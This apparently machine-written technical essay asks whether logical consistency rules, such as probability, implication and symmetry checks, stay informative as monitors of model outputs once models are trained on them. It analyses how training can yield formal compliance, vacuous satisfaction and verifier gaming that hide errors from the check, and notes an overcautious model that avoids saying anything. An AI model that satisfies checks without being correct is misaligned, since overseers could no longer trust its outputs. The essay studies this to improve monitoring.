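# Whether logical constraints stay informative as monitors once they are used in training

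## Logical rules, their two uses, and what makes a check informative

A logical constraint, or rule, is a statement in logic or arithmetic that a model's correct outputs must satisfy, and that a tester can check without knowing the right answer. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. Suppose a forecasting model gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a bill and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it will not. These add up to 115%, so the tester knows before the vote that at least one of them is wrong.

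Developers use logical rules in two ways. They test finished models against the rules, which helps most where no answer key exists, and they train models to follow them by penalising violations or rewarding compliance. It is less clear what happens when developers use the same rule for both. Training makes violations rarer, but this may be because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it now makes mistakes that the rule does not catch.

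### Negation, implication and symmetry

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of a logical rule: if a relation P holds among the inputs x₁, x₂, …, then a relation Q must hold among their true answers. The tester does not know the true answers, so she checks whether Q holds among the model's outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), … instead. In the negation rule, P is "x₂ negates x₁" and Q is "the two probabilities sum to one".

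Implication similarly gives an inequality. If A cannot happen without B, then B is at least as probable as A. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Any two probabilities in the right order satisfy this rule, so a model's probabilities can satisfy it and still be far from correct.

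Symmetry rules cover changes to the input that should make no difference. In a chess position with no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board does not change the game, so an engine's evaluation should stay the same. A similar rule applies to pairs of sentences, because if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first.

Software engineers have used such rules since 1998, under the name metamorphic testing, to address the same problem. When nobody can supply a program's correct output, they compare its outputs on related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a metamorphic relation as a condition that must hold if the program is correct, so a violation indicates a fault even when nobody can judge any single output.

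Some rules can be checked on a single output. For example, a seating plan must give every guest a chair, and the answer to a logic puzzle must have the right number of rows and use only the permitted values. These rules are cruder than the ones about probabilities, but the same reasoning shows how informative a pass or a violation is.

### One rule as a test and as a training signal

A post-hoc check tests a rule on a model's outputs without feeding the results back into training. The tester reports either the violation rate (the share of cases that break the rule) or the satisfaction rate (the share that obey it). An accurate model can still do poorly on such a check. For example, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 consistent on only 50% of its nested-negation items.

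To train on a rule, a developer turns the same test into a quantity that training can raise or lower. This can be a constraint loss, which is a differentiable penalty that grows as outputs violate the rule, or a reward that a program called a verifier gives when it accepts an output. In language-model work, training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

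In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used logical rules first to measure models' consistency and then in training. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("Neutral"). A model that scored about 90% on a standard test set broke an elementary implication rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied, failing to conclude that P contradicts Z after judging that P entails H and that H contradicts Z. Li, Gupta and colleagues then turned the implication and symmetry rules into losses and trained on them.

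In *Position*, a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) use one function for both testing and training. It takes a group of related inputs and outputs and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Its average over many groups is a test score. To turn that average into a training signal, they multiply it by a weight and add it to the ordinary training objective. The two uses differ only in whether the result is used to update the model's parameters. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy the function with useless outputs, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They advise developers to combine consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers.

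### What a violation proves and what a pass suggests

Most rules are necessary conditions for correctness. Every correct answer satisfies them, but so do many wrong ones. If a rule were a sufficient condition, any answer that satisfied it would be correct.

Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, shows the difference. The person checking replaces each number with its remainder on division by nine, which is quick to find by adding up digits, and sees whether the remainders multiply correctly. For 23 × 47 = 1081, the remainders of 23 and 47 are 5 and 2. Their product, 10, leaves remainder 1, and so does 1081. The wrong answer 1071 would fail because it leaves remainder 0, but 1801, which swaps two digits of the correct answer, would pass. All correct products pass, and so does any wrong product that is off by a multiple of nine.

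The negation rule has the same weakness, and it is easier to exploit. A model that answers "50%" to every question satisfies it perfectly.

If every correct answer obeys a rule, an answer that breaks the rule is wrong. This holds however the model was trained, so training on the rule cannot weaken the inference. When the rule relates several outputs, a violation shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. An answer that obeys the rule may still be wrong. Passing the check is evidence of correctness only to the extent that wrong answers tend to fail it, and training can change that tendency.

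The proof requires a rule that is true and a tester who evaluates it correctly, and both are hard to get with natural language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models with 36 rules from the literature, most of the form "this change to the text should not change the answer". They checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. They consider most of the false alarms inherent to using the method on natural language. This is to be expected, because a rule such as "swapping in a synonym leaves the answer unchanged" is only usually true, so a violation suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

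*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows how much the truth of the rule matters. Language models now translate word problems ("at most 200 vans", "$10 per trip") into mathematical programs for a solver, and these programs often run even though they encode the wrong problem. Li and Hai took their rules from the theory of optimisation. For example, a larger budget can never make the best available plan worse, so a program is faulty if increasing the budget from 200 to 401 raises the minimum cost from 3,540 to 3,890. Their tests flagged 0.0% of correct programs and caught 56.1% of the core formulation errors.

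Li and Hai also ran an earlier tester that used a rule of thumb instead of a theorem. It changed a quantity drastically and raised an alarm if the optimum moved by less than a set threshold. It flagged 54.9% of the same correct programs. A correct program may have spare capacity, in which case changing the capacity does not move the optimum. Li and Hai acknowledge that their own tests cannot detect a constraint that never binds in any test case, and they never treat the absence of an alarm as proof of correctness.

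### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and error after a pass

Three quantities describe how informative a check is. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The probability of error given a pass, or error after a pass, *q*, is the share of passing outputs that are nevertheless wrong. Such an output is an accepted error. If *w* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, then

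q = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

The numerator counts the wrong outputs that pass the check, and the denominator counts all outputs that pass. If the rule is true and is evaluated correctly, *f* is zero.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, put the same quantities into a practical setting, in which an AI system produces many candidate solutions to a research problem and experts have time to read only a few. The experts read whatever passes. For each valid solution that survives, the number they must read is

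1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / [p(1 − f)],

where *p* is the share of candidates that are valid. When valid solutions are rare the fraction is large, and a respectable detection rate can still leave the experts with a pile of bad candidates.

How often outputs are wrong to begin with matters as much as the check itself. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured the rates for several checks that "test necessary conditions rather than correctness itself". The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any training on the checks.

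| Task | Check | Detection rate | Error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | a few public test cases | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (programming) | a few public test cases | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and permitted values | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the same model looks for mistakes | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The two programming checks detect errors about equally well, but an answer that passes on TACO is three times as likely to be wrong as one that passes on CodeContests. The formula explains the difference. With *f* at zero, the published rates imply that about 75% of the CodeContests answers and about 94% of the TACO answers were wrong. When nearly all the answers are wrong, a check that passes one wrong answer in ten still passes many of them.

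In these numbers, a program counts as "correct" if it passed a fuller set of tests, including hidden ones. This is a stronger necessary condition, but it still does not guarantee that the program is correct. The mathematics check is not a logical rule. Between 4% and 5% of the answers it rejected were correct, so a rejection is strong evidence that an answer is wrong but does not prove it.

Testers can measure the violation rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. They can't compute *d* or *q* without knowing this, and if they knew it they would hardly need the check. For a true rule, the violation rate equals *w* × *d*, so it is a lower bound on the error rate. If 12% of answers break the rule, at least 12% are wrong. For a given violation rate, the smaller *d* is, the higher the error rate.

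### A thousand answers, before and after training

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A true rule flags 120 of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, so its detection rate is 120/200, or 60%. Of the 880 answers that pass, 80 are wrong, so the error rate after a pass is 80/880, or 9.1%.

The developer now trains the model on the rule until only 20 answers violate it, a hundred fewer than before. Training can remove a violation by making the output correct (repair) or by making it satisfy the rule while it stays wrong (formal compliance). The clerk who wrote 1071 for 23 × 47 could likewise redo the multiplication and get 1081, or change the last digit and hand in 1072, which passes the test of nines but is still wrong.

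| | Before training | After training, all repair | After training, all formal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong and flagged | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong and accepted | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Answers that pass | 880 | 980 | 980 |
| **Violation rate** | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| **Detection rate** | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| **Error after a pass** | 9.1% | 8.2% | 18.4% |

The violation rate falls from 12% to 2% in both cases. A developer who watches only that number cannot tell whether the model has halved its errors or corrected none of them.

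The detection rate falls even under repair, where the model improves. Training has removed errors the rule could detect but left the 80 it could not, so the rule misses most of the remaining errors. Someone who sees 20 violations and assumes the rule still detects 60% of errors would estimate that about 33 answers are wrong, but the true number is 100 under repair and 200 under formal compliance.

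Real training will usually produce a mixture of answers that become correct and answers that only comply with the rule. Here, 100 answers that used to fail have joined the 880 that already passed, of which 9.1% were wrong. If more than 9.1% of the new answers are wrong, meaning ten or more, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness after training than before. The threshold is lower for a better check, because a smaller share of the answers it originally passed were wrong.

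In the example, the 80 errors that the rule never caught stay fixed, but training may change them too. If the model learns something general from the rule, it may correct those errors as well. If accepted errors had shrunk in proportion to flagged ones, there would be 20 flagged errors and about 13 accepted ones. The detection rate would still be 60%, and the error rate after a pass would fall to 1.4%. The violation rate would be 2% in both cases.

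Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests with the public test cases as the verifier and then recomputed the rates. Rejections remained 100% correct under every training method, as they must when the check is a necessary condition. GRPO, a common RLVR method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average, raised the error after a pass and lowered the detection rate. Their own method, which makes rejected answers less likely but never reinforces accepted ones, reduced the error after a pass from 20.7% to 16.6% and raised the detection rate from 91.3% to 92.4%. They tested one small model on one benchmark and used the same problems for training and evaluation, so the size of the effects may not carry over. Still, the results show that a check can stay informative when a developer trains on it, and that the way training uses its verdict makes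 a difference.

The results of Li and colleagues from 2019 are harder to interpret. In one run, by their published counts, the share of sentence pairs that broke the symmetry rule dropped from 16.1% to 1.3%. Accuracy on the two labelled test sets barely changed, at 90.2% and 84.2% with the logical losses and 90.3% and 84.0% for a comparable model without them. These figures cannot show whether the model answered more pairs correctly or only complied formally, because Li and colleagues counted violations on randomly paired image captions that had no correct labels and measured accuracy on other sentences. They did find one pure case of formal compliance. With no labelled examples, the logical losses could drive every prediction to "Neutral", which satisfies both rules on every input but is wrong wherever one sentence entails or contradicts the other.

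A check's detection rate measured before training is therefore out of date afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in RLVR, concludes that these errors shift over time and that measuring accuracy once is not enough, though it rates this as only a hypothesis for verifiers that compare an answer with a known solution.

### Goodhart's law and the open question

The general worry predates machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form in 1997, saying that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law does not hold in every case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign regime, in which optimizing the measure still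 serves the goal, from a weak one, in which it becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm. The regime depends on how the gap between measure and goal behaves at the extremes.

Goodhart's law affects only one of the two inferences we can draw from checking a logical rule. A violation implies an error as a matter of logic, however much the model has been trained. But the link between passing the check and being correct is a statistical regularity, the kind Goodhart's law is about. It held for a model that wasn't trained on the rule because the rule had no influence on which mistakes the model made, so some violated it and some didn't. Training on the rule favors mistakes that don't violate it.

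How much a satisfied rule still reveals about correctness after developers have trained the model to satisfy it depends on how often training fixed the underlying error rather than just making the output comply, and on what happened to the errors the rule does not detect. The violation rate measures neither. Better training records do not help either, since Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a verifier accepts every correct answer, even the complete training record cannot reveal whether it also accepts incorrect ones.

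## What logical rules reveal about models not trained on them

Whether training on a rule makes it less informative depends partly on how informative it was before. Most measurements of how informative rules are come from models that, as far as outsiders know, nobody trained to be consistent. These models break rules often enough for testers to learn something, but testers learn much more from some rules than from others.

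### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs play so well that no human can check their evaluation of a position. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They rotated and reflected boards without pawns, exchanged the two players' positions, played forced moves (where only one move is legal), and played the engine's own recommended move. None of these should change the evaluation by much. They took 400,000 positions from master games and generated another 200,000 without pawns, which are rare in real play.

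Large violations were rare, but some were serious mistakes. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, and playing a forced move did so in 0.01%. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but its estimate dropped to 0% after that move. Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

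The violation rate also depends on how testers choose their cases. A genetic algorithm that searched for chess positions likely to expose inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that predicts human-rights rulings. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

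The forecasting test used 380 questions, which were put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Each violation was scored from 0 to 1 and counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2. For the negation rule, a violation is strong if the probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | What it requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
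|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | e.g. the predicted 100-metre record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the three simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, which links four answers.

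The legal test used the records of 1,560 real suspects. Fluri and colleagues made ten variants of each record, giving the suspect a clearly better or worse criminal history, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They think this rate is lower than in forecasting because each suspect is described by only a few features, so the model can apply a simple rule. Such a rule gives consistent decisions whether or not they are legally correct.

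### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

A violation of 0.2 on the negation rule is hard to compare with one of 0.2 on Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) puts ten rules on one scale by calculating how much money a trader could be certain of making by betting against the forecaster. The idea comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that a set of bets that wins whatever happens, known as a Dutch book, exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent.

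Paleka and colleagues built their tests from single questions, some from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold and others generated from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into groups, such as "Will P happen?", "Will Q happen?" and "Will both happen?". A language model scored how relevant the combined questions were to each other, to avoid absurd pairings, and a further check rejected groups that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answered every question separately.

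Suppose it gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. The metric treats these as prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a price from *r* to *p* earns log(*p*/*r*) dollars if the answer to that question turns out to be yes, and log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)] if it is no. Here, the trader moves both prices to 50%. Exactly one of the two answers will be yes, so the trader earns

log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041,

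or about four cents, whatever happens. No other choice of prices guarantees more. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly what 50% and 60% would give. The logarithm makes inconsistencies near certainty more expensive. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they guarantee a profit of 0.057. By this standard OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models then available, failed 58% of the negation tests built from platform questions.

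### Consistency and accuracy on resolved questions

The outcomes of these questions were already known but came after the models' training data ended. Paleka and colleagues could therefore compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. The correlation between average guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

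The rules differed widely. The table below also shows whether a forecaster that always answers "50%" would pass each rule, which follows from the rules alone.

| Rule | Always answering 50% | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
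| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Bounds on P(A and B) | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Bounds on P(A or B) | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for three events | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

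On the news questions, the three rules that the 50% forecaster fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy. On the platform questions, only two of them rank in the top three, and Paleka and colleagues tested too few forecasters to establish the pattern. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a rule that a forecaster can satisfy without knowing anything should reveal less about what the forecaster knows.

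Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure a rule's informativeness in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of true/false combinations that obey it. Rules that are easier to satisfy by chance therefore carry fewer bits. "Either this statement or its negation, but not both" allows two of four combinations and carries 1 bit, while "If A and B, then C" allows seven of eight and carries only 0.19 bits. The researchers then tested language models that had only been pre-trained, with up to 14 billion parameters, and counted how often each beat chance. No model did so on more than 23.1% of negation items. On the weaker if-then rule, the share of items on which models beat chance fell from 81.0% for the smallest Gemma model to 40.4% for the largest. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason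 worse, but the result does mean that a rising satisfaction rate need not reflect greater ability, even when nobody has trained on the rule.

Stronger models may be better at everything, which would also explain the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for consistency. Making a forecaster more consistent also does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove violations, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

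Comparing one model with itself avoids some of this difficulty. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the same ten checks on Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. The guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" rule. But it rose by 46% on negation, so a tester who used only that rule would have concluded that the model had got worse.

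### Measurements on current models

Newer models pass many of the simplest checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. The models broke this rule on 0% to 10% of items. The paper also tested the rule that a forecast should move steadily in one direction as a "dose" increases, and 28% to 33% of comparisons went the wrong way.

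Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked for a harder test and used the law of total probability. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how accurate their past reports were. It must give the probability of closure, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct values are 25.8% for "careful", 11.4% for closure if it is careful, and 37.4% if it is careless. The direct answer should therefore be

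0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models each question in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their direct answers and the calculated ones. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, their gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

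These items have known answers, so Potash could check whether inconsistent answers were less accurate. They were within every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But estimates can also be close together and still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap between estimates was 0.08, while its direct answers missed the truth by 0.34 on average. Some of that error comes from items that use words such as "usually" instead of numbers, where the intended probability is debatable.

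*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) checked all the logical relations in a set of forecasts at once. Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked 15 models, in separate sessions, about the 14 events that these ranges can form. A linear program then found the most profitable combination of bets. In one case a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, which guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average profit differed about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of the models by profit and by Brier score nevertheless had a correlation of 0.91.

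A model's violation score also depends on how testers question it. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the inconsistency. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt nearly eliminated it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two ways of getting probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B. The average negation violation was 0.293 when testers read the probability from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. Two scores are therefore comparable only if testers used the same method.

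Some inconsistency would remain even if a model learned its training text perfectly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this with a collection of texts by two authors, one of whom asserts a claim while the other denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this collection gives the claim an 80% probability when the question is formal and 20% when it is casual. If these probabilities were used as prices for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, a trader could buy at 20 cents and sell at 80 cents for a certain profit of 60 cents. Ordinary language-model training never compares the two answers, so more data or a larger model would not remove the difference.

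### Alarms about graders

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work, but the judges also need checking. If two judges disagree about an answer, at least one is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole tests. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program searches for an answer key under which every judge would reach it. If no such key exists, the program raises an alarm, which is never false because at least one judge must be below the minimum.

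In the example, two judges each label the same 25 comparisons "first better", "second better" or "tie". Judge A uses these labels 5, 10 and 10 times, and Judge B uses them 4, 18 and 3 times. Suppose the user requires each judge to be right on more than two-thirds of the cases in every category. Judge A chose "second better" only 10 times, so it can meet the requirement only if that is the correct answer in at most 14 cases. Similarly, Judge B chose "first better" 4 times and "tie" 3 times, so these can be the correct answers in at most 5 and 4 cases. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 cases, so at least one judge must fail the requirement.

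Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) gives a much lower threshold for this example, stating that any requirement above about 46% would set off the alarm. This is inconsistent with the published counts. If the second judge's answers were all correct, the first judge would be right in 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3 cases, so both judges would score above 50% in every category. The method is sound, but the alarm is less sensitive on this example than the paper reports.

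### Clashing answers and consistent errors

An alarm of this kind cannot show which judge is faulty, and rules that link several answers from one model cannot show which answer is wrong. Potash's results suggest that no general policy will settle which answer to trust. When a model's two estimates clashed badly, the calculated one was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A tester needs some questions with known answers to find out which estimate is more reliable for a given model.

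Errors that are consistent with each other are a more serious problem because they violate no logical rule. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. Real models make less extreme errors of the same kind. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that vary when a model is asked the same question repeatedly from wrong answers that stay the same. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but repeated errors were about as common or more common. All four types of error detector in the study had trouble with the repeated errors.

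A second model can help catch errors that one model repeats, since the same study found that these often differ between models, but models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models as judges, found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. If that holds generally, choosing a second judge from another provider does little to expose the errors that the two judges share.

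## How a rule becomes a loss, and how a false premise satisfies it

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A pass-or-fail verdict can't guide these adjustments, because a small change in the parameters almost never changes the verdict. A developer who wants to train on a rule must therefore replace the verdict with a number that varies smoothly with the network's outputs.

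The several ways to turn a logical rule into a loss mostly agree on which outputs fully satisfy the rule, but they differ in how they adjust a network that breaks it. The difference matters most for rules of the form "if P then Q", which a network can satisfy by predicting either that Q is true or that P is false. If training makes the network predict that P is false when it is actually true, the violation disappears but the network is still wrong. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is the best-documented way that training on a rule makes it useless as a check.

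### Soft truth values

The oldest approach comes from fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. The network's probability for a label serves as the truth value of the statement that the label applies. Each logical connective becomes a piece of arithmetic that gives the usual answer when all the values are 0 or 1. Li, Gupta and colleagues, who trained on the symmetry and implication rules for sentence pairs, list three common versions:

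| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) |

"If A then B" has two usual translations. The first is "not A, or B", which in the product version has a truth value of 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. The second has a truth value of 1 when b is at least as large as a, and b/a otherwise. The loss is minus the logarithm of the rule's truth value, so it is zero when the rule is fully true and grows without limit as the truth value approaches zero.

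Li, Gupta and colleagues point out that ordinary training on labelled examples is a special case. A label such as "contradiction" amounts to the rule "if true, then contradiction". Its premise always has the value 1, so both translations reduce to b and the loss is −log b, the standard loss for classifiers. Unlike a premise that the network predicts itself, this one is outside the network's control, so the network can lower the loss only by raising b.

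Fuzzy arithmetic can distort logic when truth values fall between 0 and 1. "A or not A" is always true in classical logic, but the product version gives it a truth value of only 0.75 when A has a truth value of 0.5. Training on this rule would penalize a network for being unsure, even though no answer could break the rule.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this by computing a real probability. They treat the network's outputs as independent coin tosses with the stated probabilities, add up the probability of every combination that obeys the rule, and take minus the logarithm:

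L = −log P(rule holds).

"A or not A" now has probability 1 and therefore zero loss. Two ways of writing the same rule always have the same loss, and making a rule stricter never lowers it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that their function is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets their full list of such requirements. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of outputs, so complicated rules need special algorithms or are infeasible to compute.

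Their simplest rule is that an image belongs to exactly one class. If a network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that exactly one is true is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.582,

for a loss of 0.54. With 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the loss is only 0.04. It makes no difference which class is the right one. Even so, adding this loss helped a great deal on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The labelled images determined what the classes were, and the loss pushed the network to classify the unlabelled ones confidently. A standard penalty on uncertainty, with no logic in it, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from confidence.

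This is large-scale repair by a rule that would make a very poor monitor, because any confident answer passes it, even a wrong one. We therefore can't judge how useful a rule is as a check from how much it helps in training.

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates rules about numbers more directly. The statement "t is at most u" becomes the loss max(t − u, 0), the amount by which t exceeds u. "And" adds the losses and "or" multiplies them, so the total is zero exactly when the outputs obey the rule. This works for distances and physical quantities as well as probabilities. It also avoids a problem with the Łukasiewicz version, where "A and B" has the value 0 when both are at 0.2 and stays at 0 after a small change to either, so gradient descent has a zero gradient there. DL2 can also search for new inputs on which the network breaks the rule and train on those. DL2 has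 no separate translation for "if P then Q" and uses "not P, or Q" instead, as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes.

### Penalties, projections and enforcement

Pres and colleagues describe two other ways to train on a rule besides adding the weighted loss to the ordinary training objective. With a hard constraint, the developer looks for the best parameter setting among those that satisfy the rule exactly. With a projection, the developer finds the distribution over outputs that obeys the rule and is closest to the model's current one, then moves the model towards it.

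For a rule that outputs either obey or break, the projection gives the semantic loss again. The closest distribution that never breaks the rule is the model's own, with the violating combinations removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between the two distributions, equals −log P(rule holds).

Developers can also build the rule into the system. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes systems that add layers to a network to make its predictions fit the constraints. One design changes the predictions as little as possible. Constrained decoding does something similar for text. At each step, a program blocks any continuation that would break the rule.

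The forecaster that gave a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing could have a final layer that divides both numbers by their sum, 1.15, giving 60.9% and 39.1%. Every pair from this layer would add up to one, so a check on the final outputs would have a detection rate of zero. The error rate among outputs that pass would then equal the error rate among all outputs.

The 115% sum was still evidence of a mistake, and a developer can keep that evidence by logging the numbers before the layer changes them. How often the layer corrects the numbers, and by how much, may therefore still be informative about the underlying network. This inference is safest if the developer added the layer after training. If the network was trained with the layer in place, its raw numbers were never meant to be probabilities by themselves, and a sum of 115% may mean nothing.

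### How the gradient divides between premise and conclusion

Suppose a network gives the premise P a probability p of 0.6 and the conclusion Q a probability q of 0.05. The rule "if P then Q" fails only when P is true and Q is false, so the semantic loss is

L = −log(1 − p(1 − q)) = −log(1 − 0.57) = 0.84.

A network produces each probability from a raw score called a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and training acts on the scores. Differentiating the loss gives the push on each:

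- down on the premise: p(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − p(1 − q)) = 0.228/0.43 ≈ 0.53
- up on the conclusion: pq(1 − q) / (1 − p(1 − q)) = 0.0285/0.43 ≈ 0.066

The push on the premise is eight times as strong. In general the ratio is (1 − p)/q, so the premise gets the stronger push whenever p and q add up to less than one. They usually will in a network that hasn't yet learned to recognise Q.

The two pushes equal the changes in probability that would result if the model conditioned its own probabilities on the rule being true. P would fall from 0.60 to 0.07, a change of 0.53, and Q would rise from 0.05 to 0.12, a change of 0.07. Training on the semantic loss therefore moves the model towards these conditioned probabilities. If the model wrongly gives Q a very low probability, training moves it towards treating P as false.

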